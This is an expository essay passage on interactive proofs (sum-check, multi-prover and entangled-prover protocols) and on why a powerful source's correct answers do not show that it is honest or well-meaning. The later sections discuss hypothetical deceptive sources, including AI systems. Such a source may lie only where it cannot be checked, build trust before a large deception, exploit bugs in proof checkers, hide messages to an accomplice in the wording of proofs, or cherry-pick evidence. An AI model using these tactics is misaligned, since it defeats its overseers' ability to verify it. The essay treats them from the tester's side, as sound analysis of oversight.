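The central part of the method is a way to check a sum that has too many terms to add up. Take g(x, y) = xy + 2x + 1. When x and y are each 0 or 1, its four values, 1, 1, 3 and 4, add up to 9. Each extra variable doubles the number of values, so 300 variables would give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. So suppose the tester can calculate g for any particular x and y but cannot add up all the values, and a prover claims the total is 9.

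They do all their arithmetic modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The tester can then use any number from 0 to 100 for x and y, not just 0 and 1. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x as an unknown, X. This gives (2X + 1) + (3X + 1), so the prover sends 5X + 2.
2. The tester tries X = 0 and X = 1 and gets 2 + 7 = 9, as claimed. The tester then picks a random number, say 10, for which 5X + 2 is 52. The prover now has to defend the smaller claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 52.
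3. The prover sends g(10, Y), which is 10Y + 21.
4. The tester checks that 21 + 31 = 52 and picks another random number, say 7, for which 10Y + 21 is 91.
5. The tester works out g(10, 7) = 70 + 20 + 1 = 91. The two results agree, so the tester accepts.

The tester has calculated g only once, at a point unrelated to the original sum. To see why this is enough, suppose a cheating prover claims the total is 10. The honest expression, 5X + 2, would give 9 at the first check, so the prover has to send something else, such as 6X + 2.

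| Step | Honest prover, claiming 9 | Cheating prover, claiming 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First expression | 5X + 2 | 6X + 2 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 7 = 9 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Value at the tester's 10 | 52 | 62 |
| Second expression | 10Y + 21 | 12Y + 25 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 21 + 31 = 52 | 25 + 37 = 62 |
| Value at the tester's 7 | 91 | 109, which leaves 8 |
| Tester's own g(10, 7) | 91, so accept | 91, so reject |

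Expressions like these describe straight lines, and two different lines meet at one point at most. The false line therefore gives the true value for at most one of the 101 numbers that the tester might pick. If the tester picks any other number, the cheat has to defend a second false claim with a second false line, which also gives the true value for at most one number (99 in the table). The cheat's chance of escaping detection is at most 1/101 in each round, so at most 2/101 overall, or about 2 per cent.

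A larger prime makes a cheating prover much less likely to succeed. If g has 300 variables and contains powers up to x³, the prover sends cubic curves, and two different cubics can meet at up to three points. With a 30-digit prime instead of 101, the prover's chance of cheating successfully over all 300 rounds is less than one in 10²⁶. The tester does 300 short checks and calculates g once, while the obvious method for the prover is to add up all 2 × 10⁹⁰ values.

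The prover must not know the tester's numbers in advance. A cheat who knew that the first would be 10 could send 90X + 61. Its values at 0 and 1 are 61 and 151, which add up to 212 and leave a remainder of 10, as the false claim requires. At 10 its value is 961, which leaves a remainder of 52, the true value. After that, the cheat could answer honestly and pass. So the tester has to choose a fresh number after each answer. A stranger who reads the exchange later has little reason to be convinced, because the two sides might have agreed on the numbers beforehand.

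A game can be turned into a sum. In a simple example, White picks x and then Black picks y, each 0 or 1, and White wins unless x is 0 and y is 1. The expression 1 − (1 − x)y is 1 when White wins and 0 when Black does. White needs one move that wins against every reply, so the prover multiplies the results of Black's replies to each White move, then adds the products. This gives 1 × 0 = 0 for x = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1 for x = 1, for a total of 1. The total is above zero exactly when White can force a win.

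Longer games alternate more additions and multiplications, and each multiplication can double the highest power in the expression. After 100 moves by Black, the prover might have to send a curve with about 10³⁰ coefficients. Shamir found that rewriting the claim with new variables can keep all the curves short.

### Proving one claim and proving an ability

Once the man has passed, the crowd can be confident that White can force a win from the opening position. This doesn't by itself show that he is a perfect chess player. Another of Aaronson's readers objected that there might be a clever trick that exploits the structure of the opening position and requires no godlike calculation.

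Some simple games have tricks of this kind. Suppose two people take turns placing coins on a round table, without overlapping, and the first to run out of room loses. The first player can always win by placing a coin in the centre and then answering each move with a coin directly opposite. Someone who knows the trick will win every game they start on an empty table, but may play badly if they join a game halfway through.

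A reader of *Heh* proposed that the prover play a whole game and prove, after each move, who was winning. The blogger replied with an invented game in which Black chooses between an easy way and a hard way. White can force a win in both, but only the hard way takes any skill. A prover playing Black can choose the easy way and prove that White wins there. The tester then doesn't learn whether the prover knows how White should play the hard way. This problem affects any test in which the prover can steer towards questions it can already answer.

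The tester needs a way of drawing problems that makes a typical one about as hard as the hardest. Suppose the tester chooses positions at random, and the prover says who can force a win from each one and then gives an interactive proof of the answer. Most of these positions may be easy. If one side has an extra queen in 99 positions out of 100, a moderate player will do very well without understanding the rest.

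For some problems this is possible. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, study problems in which a few answers to random questions are enough to work out the answer to any particular question. The expression g from the sum-check example has this property. Suppose a source offers to calculate g modulo 101 for any x and y, and the tester wants g(1, 1) but suspects that the source gets that one wrong. The tester picks a random direction, say 3 steps in x and 5 in y, and asks about the first three points that it leads to from (1, 1):

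| Point | (4, 6) | (7, 11) | (10, 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of g modulo 101 | 33 | 92 | 80 |

Along any straight line, g is at most quadratic, so the tester can calculate its value at the starting point from these three values, as Boneh and Franklin's three people did to get 91. This gives 99 − 276 + 80 = −97, which is the same as 4 modulo 101, and g(1, 1) is indeed 4. Because the direction is random, each of the three points is equally likely to be any pair of numbers. If the source gives wrong answers for 1 per cent of pairs, the chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 3 per cent. Trying several directions and taking the majority answer makes a mistake very unlikely. So anyone who can answer nearly all random questions about g can answer all of them with a little extra arithmetic.

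*Heh* credits Feigenbaum and Fortnow with showing that the hardest problems in PSPACE can all be treated similarly. *Pseudorandomness and Average-Case Complexity via Uniform Reductions* (Trevisan and Vadhan, 2007) gives a specific PSPACE problem, as hard as any in the class, for which a source's occasional mistakes can be corrected in this way. So a tester could set 1,000 suitably drawn problems and ask for a proof of each answer. A source that was wrong about 1 per cent of them would have about one chance in 23,000 of passing. For chess, this requires large boards and specially constructed positions, so it does not show that anyone plays perfectly on an ordinary board.

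The same approach probably fails for many problems that look easier. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that, if a widely held belief in complexity theory is correct, NP-complete problems such as large sudokus lack this property when the tester must fix all the random questions in advance. So a claimant who solves a thousand random sudokus may still be unable to solve the hardest ones.

### Defining the power to solve problems

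In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Computational Power*, Yung (1990) imagines that the US National Security Agency announces a fast factoring method but keeps it secret. Cryptographers would want proof, so Yung proposes having the agency factor a large random sample of numbers. If it could factor no more than half of such numbers, its chance of factoring at least three-quarters of a sample of k would be at most e^(−k/16). For a sample of 320, that bound is about two in a billion.

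A dishonest tester could exploit this by sending a number from someone else's encryption key. In Yung's full protocol, the tester therefore first proves that they already know the factors of each number, and the agency then proves that it knows them too. Neither side reveals the factors, because both use *zero-knowledge* proofs, like the one Alice used to show that she knew a secret number without giving it away. Crown Sterling, which said that publishing its results would be irresponsible, could have used such a protocol. Okamoto, Chaum and Ohta, in *Direct Zero Knowledge Proofs of Computational Power in Five Rounds*, later reduced the exchange to five messages for some problems. The tester still has to know the answers, however, and might leak them in some other way.

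Yung assumes that the problem is hard for ordinary machines, so that passing shows unusual power. Bellare and Goldreich, in *Proving Computational Ability*, which they finished in 1992 and published in 2011, define ability without that assumption. Imagine the source as a sealed box that somebody else can question as often as they like. A test proves an ability if any box that passes often enough would let its user solve the problem. More precisely, if the box passes with probability p, the user must be able to solve problems of length n in an average of no more than

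nᶜ / (p − κ)

steps, where c is a fixed number and κ is an allowance for boxes that pass without having the ability. With κ at zero, a box that passes one time in ten may take ten times as long to use as one that always passes. The definition also requires that some prover can always pass, since a test that nobody can pass would prove nothing.

Bellare and Goldreich show that a test with a single random question can meet this definition. Their example uses a function that is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. The tester sends a random output and asks for the input that produces it. One question can be enough because p is the box's real chance of passing, which the tester doesn't know. A box that can reverse the function for only 1 per cent of outputs will pass 1 per cent of the time, so a cautious tester asks more than once.

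Such a box also counts as able, because the basic definition lets the user draw many problems and solve whichever one the box can manage. Bellare and Goldreich also give a stronger version, in which the user must solve the particular problem drawn. A tester should decide in advance which version to use. The basic version is enough for finding out whether a claimant can break encryption at all, but a tester worried about one particular message needs the stronger one.

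Neither definition depends on how the prover produces the answers. Yung explicitly allows a prover who can only feed questions to a machine and read its answers. A claimant who secretly relays the questions to a friend with a data centre fits that description, so even a perfect proof of computational ability can leave the tester wrong about who has that ability.

### What one prover can never prove

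A *halting oracle* is an imaginary device that decides, for any computer program, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can do this. The device could settle some open problems in mathematics. For example, a short program can check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. This program stops if Goldbach's conjecture is false and runs for ever if it is true, so asking the oracle whether it stops would settle the conjecture.

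Suppose a claimant says it has an oracle that can tell whether any program will eventually stop. The tester could check its answers by running the programs, but running a program can confirm only that it stops. If the claimant says a program will never stop, the tester can wait for years without learning whether that is right.

No cleverer series of questions can prove that a single prover has the device, because a prover with polynomial memory can work out the best possible answers in any interactive proof. Babai credits this result to Feldman. The prover knows the tester's rules but not the tester's future random choices. Before answering, it goes through every way the conversation could continue after each possible reply and counts how often the tester would accept. If the tester uses 1,000 coin tosses, there are about 10³⁰¹ cases, but the prover can look at them one at a time, reusing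 the same memory and keeping only a few running totals. It then gives the reply most likely to make the tester accept.

A prover that works like this passes any test at least as often as one with a halting oracle. Passing therefore cannot show that a prover has the oracle, or any other power beyond PSPACE. But no known machine could go through 10³⁰¹ cases by Friday, so a source that passed by then would have either enormous speed or unknown methods. If provers have unlimited time, the tester cannot distinguish one that searched every case from one with greater powers.

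### Two provers who cannot talk to each other

The limit rises if the tester can question two provers separately, as detectives do with suspects. Ji and colleagues give an example about dividing a network, which can be restated with party guests. Suppose a host wants to split guests between two rooms to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. The tester knows that every guest quarrels with the same number of others, and that the best split separates either at least 90 per cent of the quarrelling pairs or at most 60 per cent. Two provers claim that it separates at least 90 per cent.

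The tester picks a random quarrelling pair, say Clara and David. For each prover, the tester tosses a coin to choose one of the two guests and asks which room that guest is in. The provers' answers must match if they are asked about the same guest and differ if they are asked about different guests. Provers who have agreed on a division that separates 90 per cent of the pairs always pass when asked about the same guest and pass 90 per cent of the time when asked about different guests, or 95 per cent of the time overall. If no division separates more than 60 per cent of the pairs, they can pass at most 90 per cent of the time. The tester can easily tell 95 per cent from 90 after a few thousand rounds.

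A single prover who heard both questions could always pass by naming the same room if both were about the same guest and different rooms if they weren't. When the provers are separated, neither knows what the tester asked the other, so they have to choose a room for each guest beforehand and stick to it.

In this example the division would be a certificate, but the tester hears only two answers in each round and never sees the whole division. The same approach can check certificates that are far too long to read. In January 1990 Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that two separated provers can convince a tester of anything in *NEXP*, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have certificates of up to exponential length. In their protocol, the tester puts nearly all the questions to the first prover and then repeats one of them, chosen at random, to the second. If the answers differ,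 the provers fail. The first prover therefore has to answer as if all its answers were fixed in advance, instead of adapting them to the questions it has been asked.

Keeping provers apart is as difficult as cutting a claimant off from hidden help, and for the same reasons. If two provers secretly relay their questions to one helper, they are in effect a single prover. Distance and a strict time limit can prevent this. Light takes a millisecond to travel 300 kilometres, so provers that far apart who must answer within half a millisecond cannot consult each other. But this works only if the tester knows where the provers are. Two DMT users who claim to question the same being do not count as two provers, since by their own account one mind gives all the answers.

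### Entangled provers and programs that stop

In *A visit from Alice and Bob*, Yuen tells a story about two strangers who arrive at a woman's house and prove that they can solve PSPACE problems. Then, from separate rooms, they prove that they can solve NEXP problems. She says that they may be able to do more but cannot convince her of it. They reply that they share *quantum entanglement*, a link between particles that cannot carry messages but makes measurements on them agree more often than any instructions prepared in advance could.

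A simple game shows the difference entanglement makes. Two separated players each receive a random 0 or 1 and answer with a 0 or 1. To win, they must give different answers if both received 1 and matching answers otherwise. Without entanglement they can win at most 75 per cent of the time, for example by always answering 0, but with it they can win about 85 per cent.

Entanglement could have made interactive proofs weaker, since provers might use it to coordinate their lies. For some time it was unclear whether a tester could learn more or less from entangled provers than from unentangled ones. In 2012 Tsuyoshi Ito and Thomas Vidick showed that entangled provers can still prove everything in NEXP. Anand Natarajan and John Wright then extended this to problems with certificates of doubly exponential length, the kind Yuen's strangers solve next.

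In 2020 Ji and colleagues showed that entangled provers can prove much more. They can prove any true claim that a computer could eventually confirm by searching, however long the search takes. The class of such problems is called RE, and one of the hardest is the halting problem. Ji and colleagues describe how to turn any program into a game for two separated provers. Entangled provers can win every time if the program stops, but at most half the time if it never does. A tester who sees them win twenty games in a row can conclude that the program stops, even if it would run for longer than the universe will last, with about a one in a million chance of being fooled.

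The proof depends on compressing games. It is easy to design a game that provers can always win only if a program stops within n steps, but the tester's work grows with n. Ji and colleagues found how to turn such a game into one that covers 2ⁿ steps for about the same work. Applying this method once raises 10 steps to 1,024, and applying it again raises that to about 10³⁰⁸. They removed the limit on the number of steps by making the game in effect a compressed version of itself. The tester saves work partly by making the provers generate their own questions, in a way that lets the tester catch cheating.

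The provers don't need a halting oracle to win. Two ordinary machines could run the program until it stopped, however long that took, and then prepare the entangled particles they needed. So even this protocol proves only that the program stops, not that anyone has the oracle.

The test can also show only that a program halts, not that it runs for ever. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021), an introduction to a related problem in mathematics, overstates what the test can show when it describes the provers as convincing a tester "whether or not" a program halts. If the provers lose, the program may run for ever, but they may also be incompetent or unwilling to win. No protocol of this kind can prove non-halting for every program that runs for ever. If one existed, a computer could take any program and search for winning strategies in both the halting game and the non-halting game, trying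 ever larger amounts of entanglement. It would eventually find a strategy good enough to show which game the provers could win. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no computer can do.

If Goldbach's conjecture is false, two entangled beings could therefore convince a tester that the program looking for a counterexample stops. If it is true, they could use a second program, which searches through all formal proofs and stops when it finds a proof of the conjecture. Convincing the tester that this program stops would show that a proof exists, even if it were too long for anyone to write down. Extraterrestrials who had a proof but not a short one could have given Sagan this answer. The method fails only if the conjecture is true and has no proof.

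What the provers can prove depends on the kind of entanglement they share. In the usual mathematical model, each prover measures a separate part of a shared system. In the more general *commuting-operator* model, both may measure the same system as long as the order of their measurements makes no difference. The models agree for finite systems, but Ji and colleagues' result implies that they differ for infinite ones. Lin (2025) argues in the preprint *MIP^co = coRE* that provers with the more general kind of entanglement can prove that a program never stops, but cannot in general prove that a program stops.

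A tester cannot simply use both protocols. Ji and colleagues give a game that provers with ordinary entanglement win less than half the time but provers with a more general kind can win every time. If provers had the more general kind, winning the original halting game would no longer prove that a program stops. The tester would therefore have to know which kind the provers had, and nobody knows whether the more general kind exists in nature. Experimenters could in principle find out by using a game in which the two kinds allow different win rates, but Lin notes that the known example has around 10²⁰ possible questions and answers, far too many for a laboratory.

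## Why solving power does not settle nature, honesty or aims

In the fable that Aaronson retold, a man claims to be God, but by questioning him the crowd can establish only that White can force a win at chess. A correct answer does not show that the source is what it says it is, that it tells the truth about things nobody can check, or that it means well, even when the tester has ruled out luck and prior knowledge. People who see an extraordinary answer may still draw these conclusions.

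### One answer, several possible sources

Suppose a go-between presents the factors of a fresh 617-digit number and says they came from an extraterrestrial. The same two primes could have come from a spirit, a secret laboratory that relays its answers through the go-between, or some unknown faculty of the go-between's own mind, like a savant's but far stronger. If all four sources would certainly have supplied the factors, the test should not change how likely the tester thinks each one is relative to the others.

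Rodriguez hoped that his experiment with two DMT users would show that they visit the same world. A success would show only that the number got from one person to the other and that something factored it on the way. A being that visited each of them in turn would produce the same result, even if there were no shared world.

The time a reply takes can rule out some claims about where the solver is. No known signal travels faster than light, so if the factors of a fresh number come back within an hour, the solver was within half a light-hour, or about 540 million kilometres, which is closer than Jupiter ever comes to Earth. A source that says it lives near another star would have to explain how it answered so quickly, because even the nearest one is more than four light-years away.

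A claim to be a particular dead person can be tested more neatly, with a secret that only that person knew. In 1948 the British psychologist Robert Thouless published short messages in cipher and kept the keys to himself, intending to pass them on through a medium after his death. Anyone could check a key by seeing whether it turned the letters into readable English. Thouless died in 1984, and no medium seems to have produced a working key. In the 1990s two codebreakers found one with a computer, so that key can no longer identify him. A source powerful enough to factor a 617-digit number might well be able to break a cipher too, so a working key from it would be weaker evidence of identity than one from a less powerful source.

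Other evidence could separate the four explanations, though each kind could mislead:

| Added evidence | Explanation it supports | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The signal stays in line with one star for months | Extraterrestrial | Somebody may have placed a spacecraft in that direction |
| The source knows a dead person's secret key | Spirit of that person | A strong solver could work out the key |
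| The answers stop when a certain building loses power | Hidden laboratory | The building may only pass messages on |
| The go-between succeeds without contacting the source, and other go-betweens fail | Unknown faculty of the go-between | Somebody may be secretly helping that person |

### A hundred correct answers from a liar

Suppose the tester knows that a source is either honest or deceptive and thinks the two equally likely. An honest source tells the truth about everything. A deceptive one factors every number correctly but lies about whatever the tester cannot check. Both are certain to pass a factoring test, so the likelihood ratio for each pass is 1, and the odds are still one to one after a hundred passes. A source that could factor only nine numbers in ten would have about one chance in 38,000 of passing all hundred, so the passes are strong evidence of skill even though they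 do not help the tester decide whether the source is honest.

A source's willingness to answer can be some evidence of honesty. If honest sources answer 90 per cent of requests and deceptive ones answer 60 per cent, each answer multiplies the odds of honesty by 1.5. Ten answers raise even odds to about 58 to 1, provided the source decides separately each time whether to answer. If it follows a fixed policy, only the first answer counts, as with repeated silences.

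But a pass can also count against honesty. A deceptive source that wants to be trusted has a strong reason to take the test, while an honest one may have other priorities. If deceptive sources always answer and honest ones do so 90 per cent of the time, a pass is slight evidence of deception. Cooperation is good evidence of honesty only when it would be harder or riskier for a liar than for an honest source. Factoring is no harder or riskier for a liar, but letting the tester inspect the equipment could expose a hidden laboratory posing as an extraterrestrial.

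Knowing a source's interests would help more than knowing its skill. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have backed better drugs, but the gap is large enough to make a reader wary, and testing the researchers' competence would not have revealed it. A tester usually does not know what an unknown source stands to gain.

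Asking the source about its aims doesn't help much. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) recounts an exchange with a language model about a superintelligent computer whose only aim is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model said it would not consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research, and it gave moral reasons. This is a fair reason to doubt that such a computer would have only a crude grasp of morality. It is weaker evidence about what the computer would do, since a computer that planned to harm people could give the same reply. The paper grants that a system hoping to disempower humanity "would hardly serve its goals by telling us of its plans".

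A better test of honesty uses questions on which lying would benefit the source. Suppose the tester asks 100 of them and secretly knows the answers to five, chosen at random. A source that lies on 20 of the questions has a 68 per cent chance of lying on at least one of those five, but a source that lies only on the question it cares about most has a 5 per cent chance of being caught. The method also assumes that the source can't tell which answers the tester knows, and a source much more intelligent than the tester might be good at guessing.

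### Power and good intentions

In Deuteronomy 13:1–3, a prophet or dreamer announces a sign that comes true, then urges the Israelites to follow other gods. The passage does not treat the sign as a trick or a coincidence, but the Israelites must still refuse to listen, because God is testing whether they love him.

According to chapter 18 of the same book, if a prophet speaks in God's name and his prediction does not come true, the message did not come from God. So a successful sign does not oblige anyone to follow a prophet, even though a failed one would discredit him. In the same way, a claimant who factors a number as promised gains no authority over how the tester should live.

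The rule about successful signs works only for people who already know which messages to reject, as the Israelites did from their commandments. A worshipper of Baal could have used the same reasoning to dismiss the fire that answered Elijah, and a tester with mistaken moral views could use it to reject good advice from a wise source.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a secular argument that power does not imply good intentions. He is writing about artificial minds, but much of the argument applies to any source. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, is independent of final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Because such skill is useful for any goal, he argues that nearly every level of it could in principle go with nearly every goal, including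 counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Factoring fits the thesis well, since the number field sieve finds the same primes for a bank and for a thief.

A mind could be highly intelligent without discovering what is right or wanting to do it. Bostrom draws on David Hume, who thought that a belief about what is good cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But the thesis does not depend on Hume. Even if certain moral truths would motivate everyone who fully understood them, a brilliant planner might lack the abilities needed to understand them.

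Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he chooses agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still plan his week very well.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accepts it as a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that artificial minds are bound to behave morally, but objects when people infer from it that hostile ones are likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise takes the thesis to mean that a very capable system is not guaranteed to care about human welfare or the moral good. A tester therefore cannot infer benevolence from power, but the thesis gives no reason to assume malice either. To estimate the chance that a powerful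 source means well, the tester would need to know how common good intentions are among powerful minds, and nobody has a sample from which to estimate that.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a serious objection. They accept the thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's sense but argue that general intelligence, the kind people have, includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing, and stop. They see no reason why a mind far more intelligent than ours couldn't do the same. They think the thesis would need "very substantial new arguments" to be credible for such a mind.

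This is a good objection to the idea that a superior mind could have any goal, but it is of limited help to a tester. Müller and Cannon's examples of intelligence without reflection include programs that play chess or Go better than any human but have no information about the rest of the world. A source that has only factored numbers may also lack reflection, and even one that proves theorems in many fields might never question its goals.

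Reflection also might not lead to values that humans share. Bostrom notes that an agent normally has a reason to keep its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. A mind that wants paperclips can see that fewer would be made if it stopped wanting them. He allows for exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals to value keeping promises for its own sake, and let others verify the change, so that they would be willing to make deals with it. Such verification would be more useful to a tester than any number of correct factors, but the tester would have to be able to inspect the source's goals.

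*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from goals for another reason. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together because both helped the organism survive and grow, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. If a source evolved, the tester can therefore guess some of its values. Bostrom partly agrees, since he would not be surprised if extraterrestrials cared about food, injury and their offspring. But values like these serve the source and need not benefit anyone else, just as a cat's values do not benefit a mouse.

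A more hopeful possibility is that moral truths are as real as mathematical ones. *Against Coercion* (2026) says there would then be a "decent chance" that humans and AI systems would agree about values. It also argues that a system which recognised those truths would follow them whether or not its designers liked the result. A tester might therefore find a morally perfect source's advice outrageous, and would have trouble telling that source from a bad one.

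### Can a layperson recognise a doctor?

A tester who cannot discover a source's aims might still hope that a long record of correct answers earns it some trust on other subjects. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates questions whether a layperson could even establish that record. Critias has suggested that temperance is a "science of science", which would be the ability to recognise knowledge without knowing any particular subject, such as medicine or building. Socrates asks how someone with only this ability could examine a doctor. The examiner would have to ask about health and disease and judge whether the doctor's words were true and his treatment right. Only another doctor could do that, so nobody else could tell a real doctor from a quack.

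Socrates presents this as an awkward consequence of Critias's definition, and Plato may not have believed it himself. It assumes that judging an answer takes the same skill as producing one, which is not true of factoring and not always true of medicine. Goldman points out that untrained people can see whether a treated patient recovers, and whether the recovery is faster than that of untreated patients. There are tens of thousands of medicines to choose from, so a doctor who repeatedly picks one that works is probably not guessing.

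Levy shows that such a success may be evidence of very little. If a car's new brake pads work well, the driver has evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. To find that out properly, someone would have to randomly assign many drivers to different mechanics and compare the mechanics' advice. Similarly, a correct proof shows that a source can prove a theorem, but not that the theorem was worth proving.

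A record of correct answers is the strongest evidence about unchecked answers when they are of the same kind. Suppose a source has answered 10,000 questions in chemistry, and the tester checks 300 of them at random and finds no mistakes. If 1 per cent of the answers were wrong, the chance of this result would be less than 5 per cent. The tester can reasonably rely on most of the other 9,700, as long as the source didn't know which ones would be checked. The same record is much weaker evidence about the source's grasp of history or politics. Levy notes that somebody who understands how viruses evolve will typically lack the competence to weigh the benefits of a lockdown against its costs. Skills sometimes transfer between subjects, but it can take an expert to judge when they have.

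Still, there is a good case for trusting some sources further than this. If a source has been right about astronomy, medicine and history for decades, even when everybody disagreed with it or a lie would have served it better, the simplest explanation is that it knows a great deal and reports it truthfully. It could be lying only where nobody has ever managed to check, but that needs an extra assumption. People rely on doctors and encyclopedias for similar reasons, and would know very little if they refused to. Goldman adds that if a novice has verified a few experts, the people those experts train probably deserve some trust too.

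This argument is strong against ignorance and carelessness, but weaker against a liar who is able to wait. A confidence trickster may repay several small loans on time before asking for a large one, and those repayments are not evidence of honesty because they are part of the trick. A patient liar seeking a big enough prize would have told the truth every time so far, just as an honest source would. How much to trust a long record therefore depends on how likely the tester thought such a liar was at the start. That chance may be small for a family doctor, whose motives are familiar, but the tester has no good way to estimate it for an unknown being.

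### Learning from a source without trusting it

A tester can learn a lot from a source without deciding whether to trust it. The tester should believe an answer only if it passes a check that would work just as well if the source were hostile. Hardy, for example, could prove some of Ramanujan's formulas without settling whether they came from a goddess.

An answer that the tester doesn't yet believe can still be a useful suggestion. If a source warns that a comet will hit the Earth in thirty years and says where the comet is now, the tester can point a telescope there. If the comet is there, astronomers can calculate its orbit for themselves. The tester can also reword some questions to make the answers checkable, for example by asking for a formal proof instead of an opinion on whether a theorem is true.

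The check has to be robust, because a source that understands computers better than the people who wrote a proof checker might find a bug in it and send a false proof that the checker accepts. Using several checkers by different programmers makes this harder. The tester should also avoid running a program supplied by the source if checking the program's output is enough.

Questions with only one right answer give a source the least room to hide a message in its reply. If the tester asks for the smaller factor of a semiprime, the source can choose only whether and when to send it. A formal proof allows far more choice. If it has 20 places where either of two wordings would be valid, the source can choose among 1,048,576 versions, enough to encode any four-letter word for an accomplice. A tester who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can run the proof through the checker and then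 delete it without reading it.

This method protects the tester from believing false answers, but does little else. A recipe for a poison may pass every check and still be dangerous to have. The method also excludes most of what people would want to ask a wise being, because advice about what to do or value rarely comes with a proof that they can easily check. A patient can check, at least roughly, a claim that an operation adds two years to the average life, but no calculation will confirm that the patient ought to want those years if they would be painful.

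A source can mislead even if every statement it makes passes the check. Suppose researchers have run 200 sound trials of a medicine that does nothing. By the usual statistical standard, about five of them will show a benefit by chance. A source that wants people to take the medicine can send the tester only those five. The tester looks up each trial, finds that it happened as described, and wrongly concludes that the medicine works. Asking for every trial, or picking some at random from a public register, would prevent this. It is harder to guard against a source that gives complete and accurate answers but chooses which subjects to bring up.
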